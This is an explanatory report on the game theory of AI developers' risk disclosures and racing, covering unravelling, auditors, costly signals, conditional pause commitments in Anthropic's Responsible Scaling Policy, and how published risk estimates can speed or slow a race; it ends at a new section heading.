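Verifiable disclosure is evidence that a developer can withhold but not fake. It is at the opposite extreme from cheap talk, which anyone can fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where people can lie but are penalized for it. For instance, investors may sue a company that misleads them.

In the early 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that people with verifiable evidence will end up disclosing all of it, even the bad parts. This argument is known as unravelling. Suppose, for example, that tests give each developer's model a danger grade from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely, and that every developer wants customers to think its grade is low.

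1. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 5.5. Developers with grades of 1 to 5 would do better by publishing.
2. Customers would then know that a silent developer's grade was between 6 and 10, or 8 on average. So developers with a 6 or 7 would publish.
3. Silence would now mean a grade of 8, 9 or 10, with an average of 9, so developers with an 8 would publish.
4. Silence would now mean a 9 or a 10. Those with a 9 would publish, and customers would know that any developer still silent had a 10.

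In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes extremely sceptical customers, who assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. If readers treated AI risk reports the same way, it would not matter much that developers write their own, because readers would count any gap against them.

The argument assumes that publishing has no downside and that customers can tell when a developer is withholding something. Neither is true of AI. Publishing test results can reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model. A developer may also be silent because it hasn't run the test. If there is a 50 percent chance of this in the example, customers will assume that a silent developer's grade is about 6.4 on average. Developers with grades of 1 to 6 will publish, but those with grades of 7 to 10 can stay silent and be mistaken for developers that haven't run the test.

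Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then presents the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better. Anyone who has time to read only part of a report hundreds of pages long is in the same position. Milgrom's buyer at least knows how many facts the seller has, but a rival may not know how many tests a developer ran.

With AI, readers may also not know what a developer wants them to believe. A sceptical reader takes silence to mean whatever the developer would least like it to mean. If the developer wants customers to think its model is safe, silence suggests danger, but if it wants to frighten rivals into slowing down, silence suggests that it has found nothing frightening. A rival that suspects both motives can't draw a clear conclusion from silence, so unravelling may never start.

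People are also less sceptical of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game where a sender could disclose information to a receiver or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback about what it had concealed. Senders' predictions of how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected to gain more from silence withheld more.

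Investors and customers may be much like those receivers. They seldom learn what a developer left out of a report, and they can't learn from repeated catastrophes. Rivals are probably more suspicious, since they run similar tests and know what a full set of results looks like. A developer that leaves results out could therefore benefit with its investors while losing credibility with its rivals.

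### What auditors can and cannot change

An outside auditor can turn some cheap talk into verifiable evidence. If an auditor confirms that a developer ran a test and got the result it reported, rivals no longer have to take the developer's word for it. Auditors can also check whether a developer is keeping a promise to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with delayed detection, a firm that secretly returns to full speed gains a lead of

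*L* × (1 − *g*),

where *L* is the time before its rival notices and *g* is the agreed pace as a fraction of full speed. If the agreed pace is 40 percent and the rival takes six months to notice, the cheating firm gains a lead of 3.6 months. If the rival notices within one month, the lead is about 18 days. Fudenberg and Koh mention an embedded evaluator such as METR as one way to track a firm's internal research. But however short the delay, both firms racing remains an equilibrium.

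Auditors achieve much less if the developer chooses what they see. In the example with ten tests, suppose an auditor confirms that B's three alarming results are genuine. A's belief that the danger is high stays at 29 percent, because A already believed the results were real and doubted only that they were typical. If the auditor had chosen the three tests, A's belief would have risen to 67 percent. An auditor who had seen the complete record could also confirm that B had left nothing out, as the unravelling argument requires.

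Several proposals try to provide that assurance without making everything public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that researchers share model weights, prompts or records of tests with vetted outsiders, who would try to reproduce the results. Researchers who can't yet share something would register that it exists and explain why they are withholding it, so readers would at least know it was missing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require authors to list each safety claim and the evidence needed to evaluate it. Authors could mention claims that rest on the most restricted evidence, but could not use them to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold.

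Both proposals are for research papers, so a developer could avoid the conference's rules by publishing its claims on its own website. The second proposal would also have a confidential panel check whether evidence is really too sensitive to publish. A company is unlikely to accept that check unless it has something to gain.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites work by Charnock and colleagues, who distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time for the evaluation. They argue that restricting outside auditors' access also makes them more likely to miss real problems and erodes trust in the results. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that auditors never report a flaw that isn't there. If auditors with full access would find a real flaw 90 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2 percent. If restricted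 auditors would find it only half of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to only about 11 percent. A report of a flaw is equally convincing in both cases, so restricting access weakens a developer's reassurances more than its warnings.

Even full access may not be enough if auditors can only watch what a model does. *Position* (2026) argues that testing a model's behavior cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask for. Research into how models work internally might eventually help, but according to the paper, the largest developers other than Anthropic have moved away from the most ambitious versions of such work.

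## If one developer holds back at visible cost, do the others follow?

A developer whose reports and auditors fail to convince its rivals can still send a costly signal, such as shelving a finished model. A costly signal is an act that others believe because someone bluffing would not find it worth the expense. Rivals must then judge whether the developer will go on holding back and, if they think it will, decide whether to hold back too.

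### What makes restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) builds on a distinction the political scientist James Fearon drew in 1997 between tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands by doing something that will leave it worse off if it later breaks its word, such as making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. It sinks costs by spending something now that it won't get back, whatever it does next. Mobilising troops does some of both, since it costs money immediately and makes fighting more attractive later.

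Patell and Guest add two more kinds of cost. Installment costs are ones the sender must pay later, whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are ones it pays at the start but can recover by keeping its word, as with money in escrow.

They compare all four in a game between two states. State A, which stands for the United States, is about to develop AI powerful enough to dominate State B. Only A knows whether it is restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating B, or aggressive.

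1. A chooses how costly a signal to send.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack before A's new power arrives.
3. If B has not attacked, A gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, dominating B is worth 60 to an aggressive A, and B would rather fight than be dominated.

| Signal | When A bears the cost | Can it stop an aggressive A from exploiting its advantage? | Can it show which type A is? |
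|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if A exploits its advantage | Yes, if the cost is at least 60 | Only under an extra condition |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens | No | No |
| Installment costs | Later, unless war comes first | No | No |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a refund if A holds back | Yes, if the cost is at least 60 | Only under an extra condition |

Sunk costs fail to show that A is restrained because an aggressive A has more to gain from being trusted. A restrained A would give up as much as 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 80, since it would avoid the war and then also dominate B. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore deter a restrained A too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

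With a penalty of 60 for breaking a promise, both types make the promise and keep it. B still doesn't know which type it faces, but it no longer needs to. The promise reveals A's type only if an aggressive A fears losing its advantage so much that it would rather fight now than leave the advantage unused. In the example, an aggressive A must lose at least 20 by leaving it unused, and the penalty must be at least 80. Only a restrained A would then make the promise.

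AI companies, which don't face preventive war, worry that a developer will persuade its rivals to pause and then race ahead. Sunk costs can sometimes show that a developer is sincere, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose a sincere developer puts the risk at 0.35 and a determined racer puts it at 0.20. If the rival pauses, the sincere developer pauses too and gets 40 instead of −28.75, a gain of about 69. The racer gets 60 instead of 5, a gain of 55. A developer that visibly gave up 60 would therefore prove its sincerity, because a racer would lose more than it gained by doing the same.

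A sacrifice shows that a developer is sincere only if the second racer adds danger. If the second racer adds none, the sincere developer gains 42.5 and the racer gains 40, but a racer who put the risk at 0.10 would gain 45. That racer would accept a larger sacrifice than the sincere developer, so the sacrifice would not be evidence of sincerity.

A developer can show it is sincere with much less sacrifice by tying its hands, that is, by agreeing to a penalty for breaking its promise. The racer who puts the risk at 0.20 gets 60 by breaking its promise and 40 by keeping it, so a penalty of just over 20 is enough to make it keep the promise. The sincere developer never incurs the penalty. By this reasoning, a completed sacrifice such as OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 is weaker evidence of how a developer will behave in future than a penalty for speeding up again would be.

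Patell and Guest see two further obstacles, both of which apply to companies. The first is that powerful AI could make today's penalties trivial. A fine that would ruin a company now might not deter it once it leads a vastly larger industry. Patell and Guest suggest that deposits could grow over time, or that a state could keep some of its AI chips where others could seize them. A company may be easier to hold to such a deal than a dominant state, because courts can still enforce a contract against a company.

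The second obstacle is that the sender can change. If a restrained A has a probability *p* of turning aggressive before its advantage arrives, B should wait only if

*p* ≤ cost of war ÷ cost of being dominated.

Suppose B would lose 20 in a war and 100 if A dominated it. Even a 21 percent chance that A will change and do so makes war the better choice for B, because its expected loss without war is 21. A company can also change, whether through a new chief executive, new shareholders or a reversed decision.

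But complete reassurance may be unnecessary. Patell and Guest argue that real adversaries are unsure whether AI can deliver such an advantage, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent a war. Likewise, developer A in the worked example needs to be only 38 percent sure that B will pause.

### When belief brings imitation

Tan's cancellation result shows that belief is not enough if a rival is sure the race will continue. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies that can keep adjusting to each other might slow down even if they care only about profit.

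At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading company. The safety threshold is the capability that society can handle, given the state of safety research and of its institutions. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both companies face a hazard rate of catastrophe that may rise with the gap. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits.

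Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the lower rate at which its rival's progress reduces them. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold. If the companies start level with each other and exactly at the threshold, there are three possibilities:

- **Only racing** is an equilibrium when the hazard rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing makes both companies' profits grow faster than pacing does, and the extra growth outweighs the danger.
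- **Both racing and pacing** are equilibria when the hazard rate is between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*. Each company would prefer that both pace, but will race if it expects the other to race for ever.
- **Only pacing** is an equilibrium when the hazard rate is above (1 − *g*)*α*. A company with a lead then gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does.

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard rate that would make racing equally valuable.

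The table applies their formulas to made-up numbers. In this example, a company's own racing raises its profits at a rate of 60 percent a year, its rival's racing lowers them at 40 percent, and the threshold rises at half the speed of racing. Companies discount future profits at 30 percent a year.

| Hazard rate per year above the threshold | Chance of catastrophe within a year | Equilibria if each company sees the other's progress at once | Longest delay in seeing it that still allows pacing |
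|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | Racing | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.11 | 10% | Racing or pacing | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14% | Racing or pacing | 15 months |
| 0.20 | 18% | Racing or pacing | 35 months |
| 0.40 | 33% | Pacing | Any |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of racing speed instead of 50 percent, the hazard rate at which pacing becomes possible would fall from 0.10 to 0.04, and the rate at which racing stops being an equilibrium would fall from 0.30 to 0.12.

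In this model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so when the leader slows, the danger stays lower until its rival catches up. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower keeps racing until it draws level, and then both companies pace. An observer might see the follower still racing and conclude that the leader's pause had failed, when the follower was about to match it. The leader has to give up its lead, and if it is already too far above the threshold, it never stops to wait for safety to catch up, because that would take too long.

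Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company at the threshold has a small lead. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 times its current profit. If it slows down and its rival draws level and keeps racing, the company resumes racing and gets 0.340, or 1.5 percent less. Their formulas also imply that it gets 0.370, or 7 percent more, if the rival draws level and then slows down too. So the company should try slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

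That percentage depends on inputs that Fudenberg and Koh chose for illustration, but it is low mainly because the company can see what its rival does and start racing again. Because the company can reverse a pause, it risks little by trying one, and the pause is weak evidence of how long the company would hold out.

Companies use new models internally before they release them. This delay makes pacing harder because a company that races secretly has time to build a lead. Each company can promise to pace as long as everything it sees is consistent with pacing, and to race forever if it sees anything else. But a rival that starts racing late can only match the first company's speed, so the first company keeps its lead until a catastrophe happens.

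The last column of the table shows that companies can tolerate a longer delay when the risk is higher, because a company that races in secret also exposes itself to the danger. At a hazard rate of 0.11, each must see what the other is doing within about three months, and at 0.15 they have more than a year. A convincing high risk estimate could therefore make up for some weakness in monitoring. But with any delay, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, even at the highest hazard rate in the table.

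The model makes pacing look easier than it is by assuming that there are only two companies and that both know where the safety threshold lies. The threshold experiments suggest that this knowledge helps a great deal. But the model also assumes that the companies ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took any of that harm into account.

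### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan gets a less hopeful result from a model with three equal developers. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. At full speed, which means a 50 percent share, the developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way.

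Gan then holds one developer to a lower share and works out how the other two would respond.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's response | Risk if one developer is restrained | Risk if a rule holds all three to that share | Part of the rule's benefit that one developer achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

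The share of 0.06 percent would be best for the three developers jointly, and it stretches the 18 months to 69. When one developer adopts it alone, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. By Gan's formula, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent if the rivals didn't slow down at all, so imitation accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point fall.

The rivals respond so weakly because they are still competing for a commercial prize. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A developer choosing for itself delays only if the reduction is at least 0.083. About 0.075 of that threshold comes from competition for the prize. The rest comes from impatience and from each developer bearing only a third of the danger it adds.

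Rivals might even speed up. When one developer drops back, each of the others is more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But the contest between those remaining also becomes closer, so a month's head start matters more. For small acts of restraint with *N* developers, Gan finds that the rivals slow down only if

prize ÷ value that each developer keeps without winning > *N*(*N* − 2).

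The prize must therefore be worth more than 3 times that value with three developers, 8 times with four and 15 times with five. In Gan's main case, there are three developers and the prize is worth exactly 3 times that value, so the other developers don't respond to a very small act of restraint.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, so none of these figures is a forecast. For instance, Gan assumed that racing developers would spend 50 percent of their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. No contest strength produces that share if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. The general result, that one developer holding back alone achieves much less than a rule for all three, is easier to trust than the 57 or 27 percent figures.

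The two models differ most in what rivals can do after seeing restraint. In Gan's model, developers choose one speed for the whole period, so none can say it will slow down if the others do and speed up if they don't, as companies can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's model probably underestimates imitation if real developers can observe one another quickly, but it may be closer to the truth if most of their progress is secret.

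Gan finds one way to slow the race without a rule about speed. If every developer immediately published all of its capability findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals, which the model does not include. Publishing risk estimates would not slow the race in this way, because each developer would keep its technical lead. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race either, because its audits leave each developer free to choose its speed.

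### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that achieves little by holding back alone can promise to hold back if the others do. In the worked example, this protects it from getting −35 by pausing while its rival races. But if A promises to pause once B has paused, and B promises the same about A, both can race forever without breaking their promises, so something else has to start the pause.

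Under coordinated pausing, developers agree in advance that if testing shows that any of their models has a specified dangerous ability, all of them will stop the related work until they have suitable safeguards. For this to work, every developer has to learn of the result and expect the others to act on it. A developer that would have to stop because of its own test results also has a reason to test less thoroughly, unless someone else runs the tests.

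Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, also tied a pause to what a model could do, but it bound only Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. People later disagreed about whether such promises meant pausing even if rivals didn't. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant quotes an earlier description of the promises, under which a company would delay if its safeguards weren't ready. The participant argues that it would be odd to assume an exception for when rivals don't delay.

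In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now recommends safeguards for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. What it does commit to depends on its competitors:

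| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
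| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments don't cover the case in which several developers are equally advanced and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case, a developer would have to hold back without knowing whether the others would follow.

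In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits while its rival catches up, and then both companies pace. The first commitment is similar, but under Anthropic's policy the promise to wait lapses once the lead is gone. Any further delay depends on the second commitment, which a single careless competitor can cancel. If three competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, all three would meet it only about half the time.

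Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is stronger than Gan's model suggests, because Gan assumes that all developers are equally careful. If the most careful developer pauses, that removes less of the danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

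Anthropic's old promise was informative, however, because it bound the company. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. If that view spreads, the change will have weakened other companies' promises as well as Anthropic's. But an unconditional promise is also worth little if rivals expect the company to abandon it under pressure, and a narrower one may be easier to keep.

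Anthropic has since qualified the change, clarifying in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the commitments don't cover. A rival can't easily base plans on that statement, because it doesn't specify what would lead to a pause or how long one would last.

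The condition that triggers the two promises to delay has also changed. In February, a model was "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualified if overall AI progress had doubled in speed, or Anthropic expected it to, for reasons plausibly linked to automated research. Steady progress would not count, even if it would have slowed without AI tools. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define, and it judges for itself whether its models have crossed it.

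The policy also allows Anthropic to publish a high estimate of risk and carry on. If the company judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, it can justify continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Rivals would then see that Anthropic was worried but had not stopped.

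Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. A rival that paused because of one of these promises could therefore lose that assurance without warning. A fixed notice period, long enough for the rival to restart its own training, would make the promise safer to rely on.

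## Can publishing a risk estimate make a race more dangerous?

A risk report can make rivals race harder even if they fully believe it, because evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence of how capable it is. For example, when news broke in August 2026 that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, rivals could learn about both the danger and how advanced the model was.

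### When a report shows who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range that starts at 0, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

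Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and team A's capability is 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster if it wins. If both capabilities are public, A's safety level equals its lead over B, up to the maximum of 1. A then chooses complete safety if B's capability is 0.4, but cuts its safety level to 0.3 if B's capability is 1.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

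The table applies their formulas to all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity | Highest possible capability | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners, and doing so adds danger in every case where it would have won anyway. Publication lowers the risk in the third row, where the teams are less hostile and differ less in capability. With five hostile teams, it makes almost no difference. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust the teams would need to reach an agreement.

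In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A's chance of winning becomes

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × A's lead in score)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 2 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 20.

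Publishing capabilities now makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, publication raises the risk only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that cutting safety achieves little, and rivals who can see the gap between them quickly become more careful. Rivals who can't see the gap become careful more slowly, because they never learn when it is too large to close.

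Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival. The United States sped up its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no such race. But secrecy did harm when the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. These cases make the effects plausible but can't confirm the model, since each has other possible explanations.

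Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one and researchers are sure what it takes to build it. AI fits that description if more computing power reliably produces better models, but not if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Publication reveals less when rivals can already test one another's released models. A risk report on an unreleased model reveals the most, but rivals would also need that report the most if they were to stop in time.

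Neither model includes new information about the danger itself. A report that showed two developers were level might still slow them down if it also convinced them that the danger was much greater than they had thought.

### A calm start and a late sprint

The effect of monitoring may also change as the race goes on. Tan considers thorough verification, such as tracking computing hardware and requiring independent safety audits. While these checks show that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. In the earlier example from Tan's model, the leader can wait until the system is worth 57 instead of 14.

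Later, the same checks may show a lagging player that its rival is nearly ready. That player may then deploy an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. Tan calls this "breakout" instability. A risk report could trigger it by revealing that a model had passed the last capability threshold before deployment.

Tan therefore wants to combine verification with sharing the prize, so that a player who sees that it is about to lose has less reason to sprint. The share that the follower needs is

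(1 − *π*)*D* ÷ (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*),

where *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *D* is each player's loss in a catastrophe and *I* is the cost of deployment. With the earlier values of 70 percent, 100 and 10, the share is 43 percent. With a system worth 40, both players want to lead if the winner takes everything. With a 43 percent share for the follower, the leader expects −24 and the follower −18, so neither does. Neither would want to lead until the system was worth 100, which is also where the two of them together stop losing by deployment. The required share rises towards half as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

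Tan's model contains no monitoring, and the sprint is an argument he adds to it. The argument also depends on the race having a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing has no finish line, and in it faster detection only makes restraint easier to sustain. Even with a finish line, some laggards would not sprint. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivalry is moderate or if the laggard is not very capable. The danger is therefore greatest when the rivalry is bitter and both sides are capable.

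A plan to share the prize might fail because a winner as dominant as Tan imagines could refuse to pay. Patell and Guest raised the same problem with penalties for breaking a promise.

### Too much weight on one figure

A public estimate can also do harm because it is inaccurate and everyone relies on it. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want their actions to fit both the facts and what others do. Each person has a private estimate of the facts, and everyone sees the same public estimate. The public estimate is a better guide to what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. This game has only one equilibrium, unlike some of the global games described earlier, so the harm comes entirely from the error in the public estimate.

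Suppose the danger is a score from 0 to 100, and each developer tries to set its level of caution to match. Private readings are typically off by 5 points and the published figure by 10. On accuracy alone, the published figure deserves a weight of 20 percent. Its actual weight is

public precision ÷ (public precision + (1 − *r*) × private precision),

where *r* is how much developers care about matching one another, from 0 to 1, and precision is again 1 divided by the square of the typical error. If *r* is 0.75, the weight is 50 percent. When the true score is 40 and the published figure is 50, a developer whose own reading was exactly right sets its caution at 45 instead of 42.

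| Typical error of the published figure | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Typical error in developers' caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | – | – | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6% | 20% | 5.7 |
| 14.1 | 11% | 33% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 7.1 | 33% | 67% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 4.1 |

In this example, a published figure helps developers only if its typical error is below about 7 points. Morris and Shin add that people may gather less information of their own if gathering it is expensive and they expect to rely on the public figure. A standard published estimate could therefore lead developers to run fewer tests.

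Many readers took the paper as a case against transparency. Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, used the same model to argue the opposite. Making a public figure more accurate does harm only if people care more about matching one another than about the facts, and if the figure has less than one-eighth of the precision of a private reading. In the table, this harm occurs when the error falls from 20 to 14.1. Publishing a figure as accurate as a private reading is always better than publishing nothing. Svensson thought central banks, the usual subject of this debate, would easily meet that standard because they spend far more on analysis than any private forecaster.

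Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a response with the same title, but added two qualifications. If people care almost entirely about matching one another, the public figure is worth publishing only if it is nearly as accurate as a private reading. A public figure can also do harm if it repeats an error that people already share. In one version of their example, a figure with half the precision leads to slightly better decisions because its errors are unrelated to those in the private readings.

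Svensson's defence probably holds for a developer's report on its own model, since nobody else has tested that model as thoroughly. It is less convincing for an executive's personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which could easily be less accurate than what other developers already know. Shared errors matter too, because leading developers run similar tests. An evaluator using different methods might help more than another run of the usual tests, even if the evaluator's results were somewhat less precise.

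Developers may also react too little to a published risk estimate. Morris and Shin find that people who prefer to do the opposite of others rely too heavily on their own information. If developer A finds racing more attractive when developer B drops out, a published warning may influence A less than it should.

### When a low figure encourages speed

Even an accurate estimate that reveals nothing about capability can end restraint if it shows that the danger is lower than developers thought. In the earlier worked example, in which a second racer adds danger, mutual pausing is an equilibrium only when the risk is at least 0.30. Suppose both developers privately believe the risk is 0.35 and are pausing. If someone then publishes convincing evidence that the risk is 0.25, each will want to race whatever the other does. When both race, each expects a payoff of −6.25, compared with 40 if both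 had kept pausing, so the correction leaves them worse off.

Even if publishing a low risk estimate would speed up a race, that doesn't mean developers should withhold it. Rivals would soon take silence to mean that the estimate was low. Lower risk is also a good reason to go faster, as long as the estimate is right.

In Tan's model, an estimate that understates the risk does the most harm to a player with no close rival. Suppose a report puts the chance that a system is safe at 90 percent when it is really 70 percent. A player on its own would then deploy once the system was worth 22, instead of waiting until it was worth 57. If the system is worth 40, the player expects to gain 16 but loses 12 on average. Two players in a close race would hardly change their behaviour, because they were already going to deploy too early and their threshold falls only from 14 to 11.

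Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, faced a similar decision. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the team showed that this was unlikely, but Teller and others kept worrying until after the first test. The low estimate was right, but the people who made it were hardly neutral, because they were also working on the bomb and feared that Germany would build one first.

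A report can guard against careless readings by stating which model, safeguards and period its figure covers. It can also allow for errors in its method. If the tests suggest a risk of 1 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that they are unsound and the risk is actually 20 percent, the figure to publish is about 2.9 percent.

### Disclosing less, and what it costs

A developer could publish its estimate of the risk without the capability results behind it. For instance, it could say a model had passed an agreed limit but withhold the scores and methods. Rivals would then learn less about how far ahead the developer is and how to copy its work. But they couldn't repeat the tests, so they would have to take the developer's word for the result. Some information about capability would still get out, because a developer that says it can't yet contain a model implies that the model is powerful.

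Publishing a range would discourage readers from relying too much on an uncertain number, but cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments collapsed when players knew only a wide range for the threshold. A range also lets each reader choose the end that suits them. In the worked example, a risk of "0.25 to 0.45" could mean that A should race, do whatever B does, or pause.

Publishing less often but more accurately is another way to limit the influence of errors. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly figures were unsettling financial markets. For AI, the drawback would be delay. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies facing a hazard rate of 0.11 a year could sustain pacing only if each saw the other's progress within about three months. A report every six months would be too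 slow unless they had some other way to check each other's progress.

A developer could also share a risk estimate with only some rivals. Svensson cites work by Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann in which, under certain conditions, more public information is beneficial if only some people receive it. But selective disclosure gives up common knowledge, which was the main reason to publish instead of talking privately. The rivals left out would also have reason to suspect a private deal.

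A third party could examine all the evidence and publish only its judgement of the danger. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator's skill and independence, and the developer would have to trust it to keep secrets.

Announcing only when two developers were far apart would calm the race in those cases, but developers who heard nothing would know they were close. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues with two teams and capabilities between 0 and 2, the gap is at least 1 in a quarter of cases. If the evaluator announced only those gaps, the teams would know in every other case that they were less than 1 apart, and the leader would have a reason to cut safety. To keep close rivals from finding out, the evaluator would have to stay silent about large gaps too.

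## How accurate are the risk estimates developers publish?

Whether a published risk estimate does good or harm depends partly on how accurate it is. Nobody can directly check an estimate for an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. Indirect checks include looking at how developers arrive at their estimates, whether outsiders who see the evidence agree, and how well people predict smaller things.

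### From evidence to a grade

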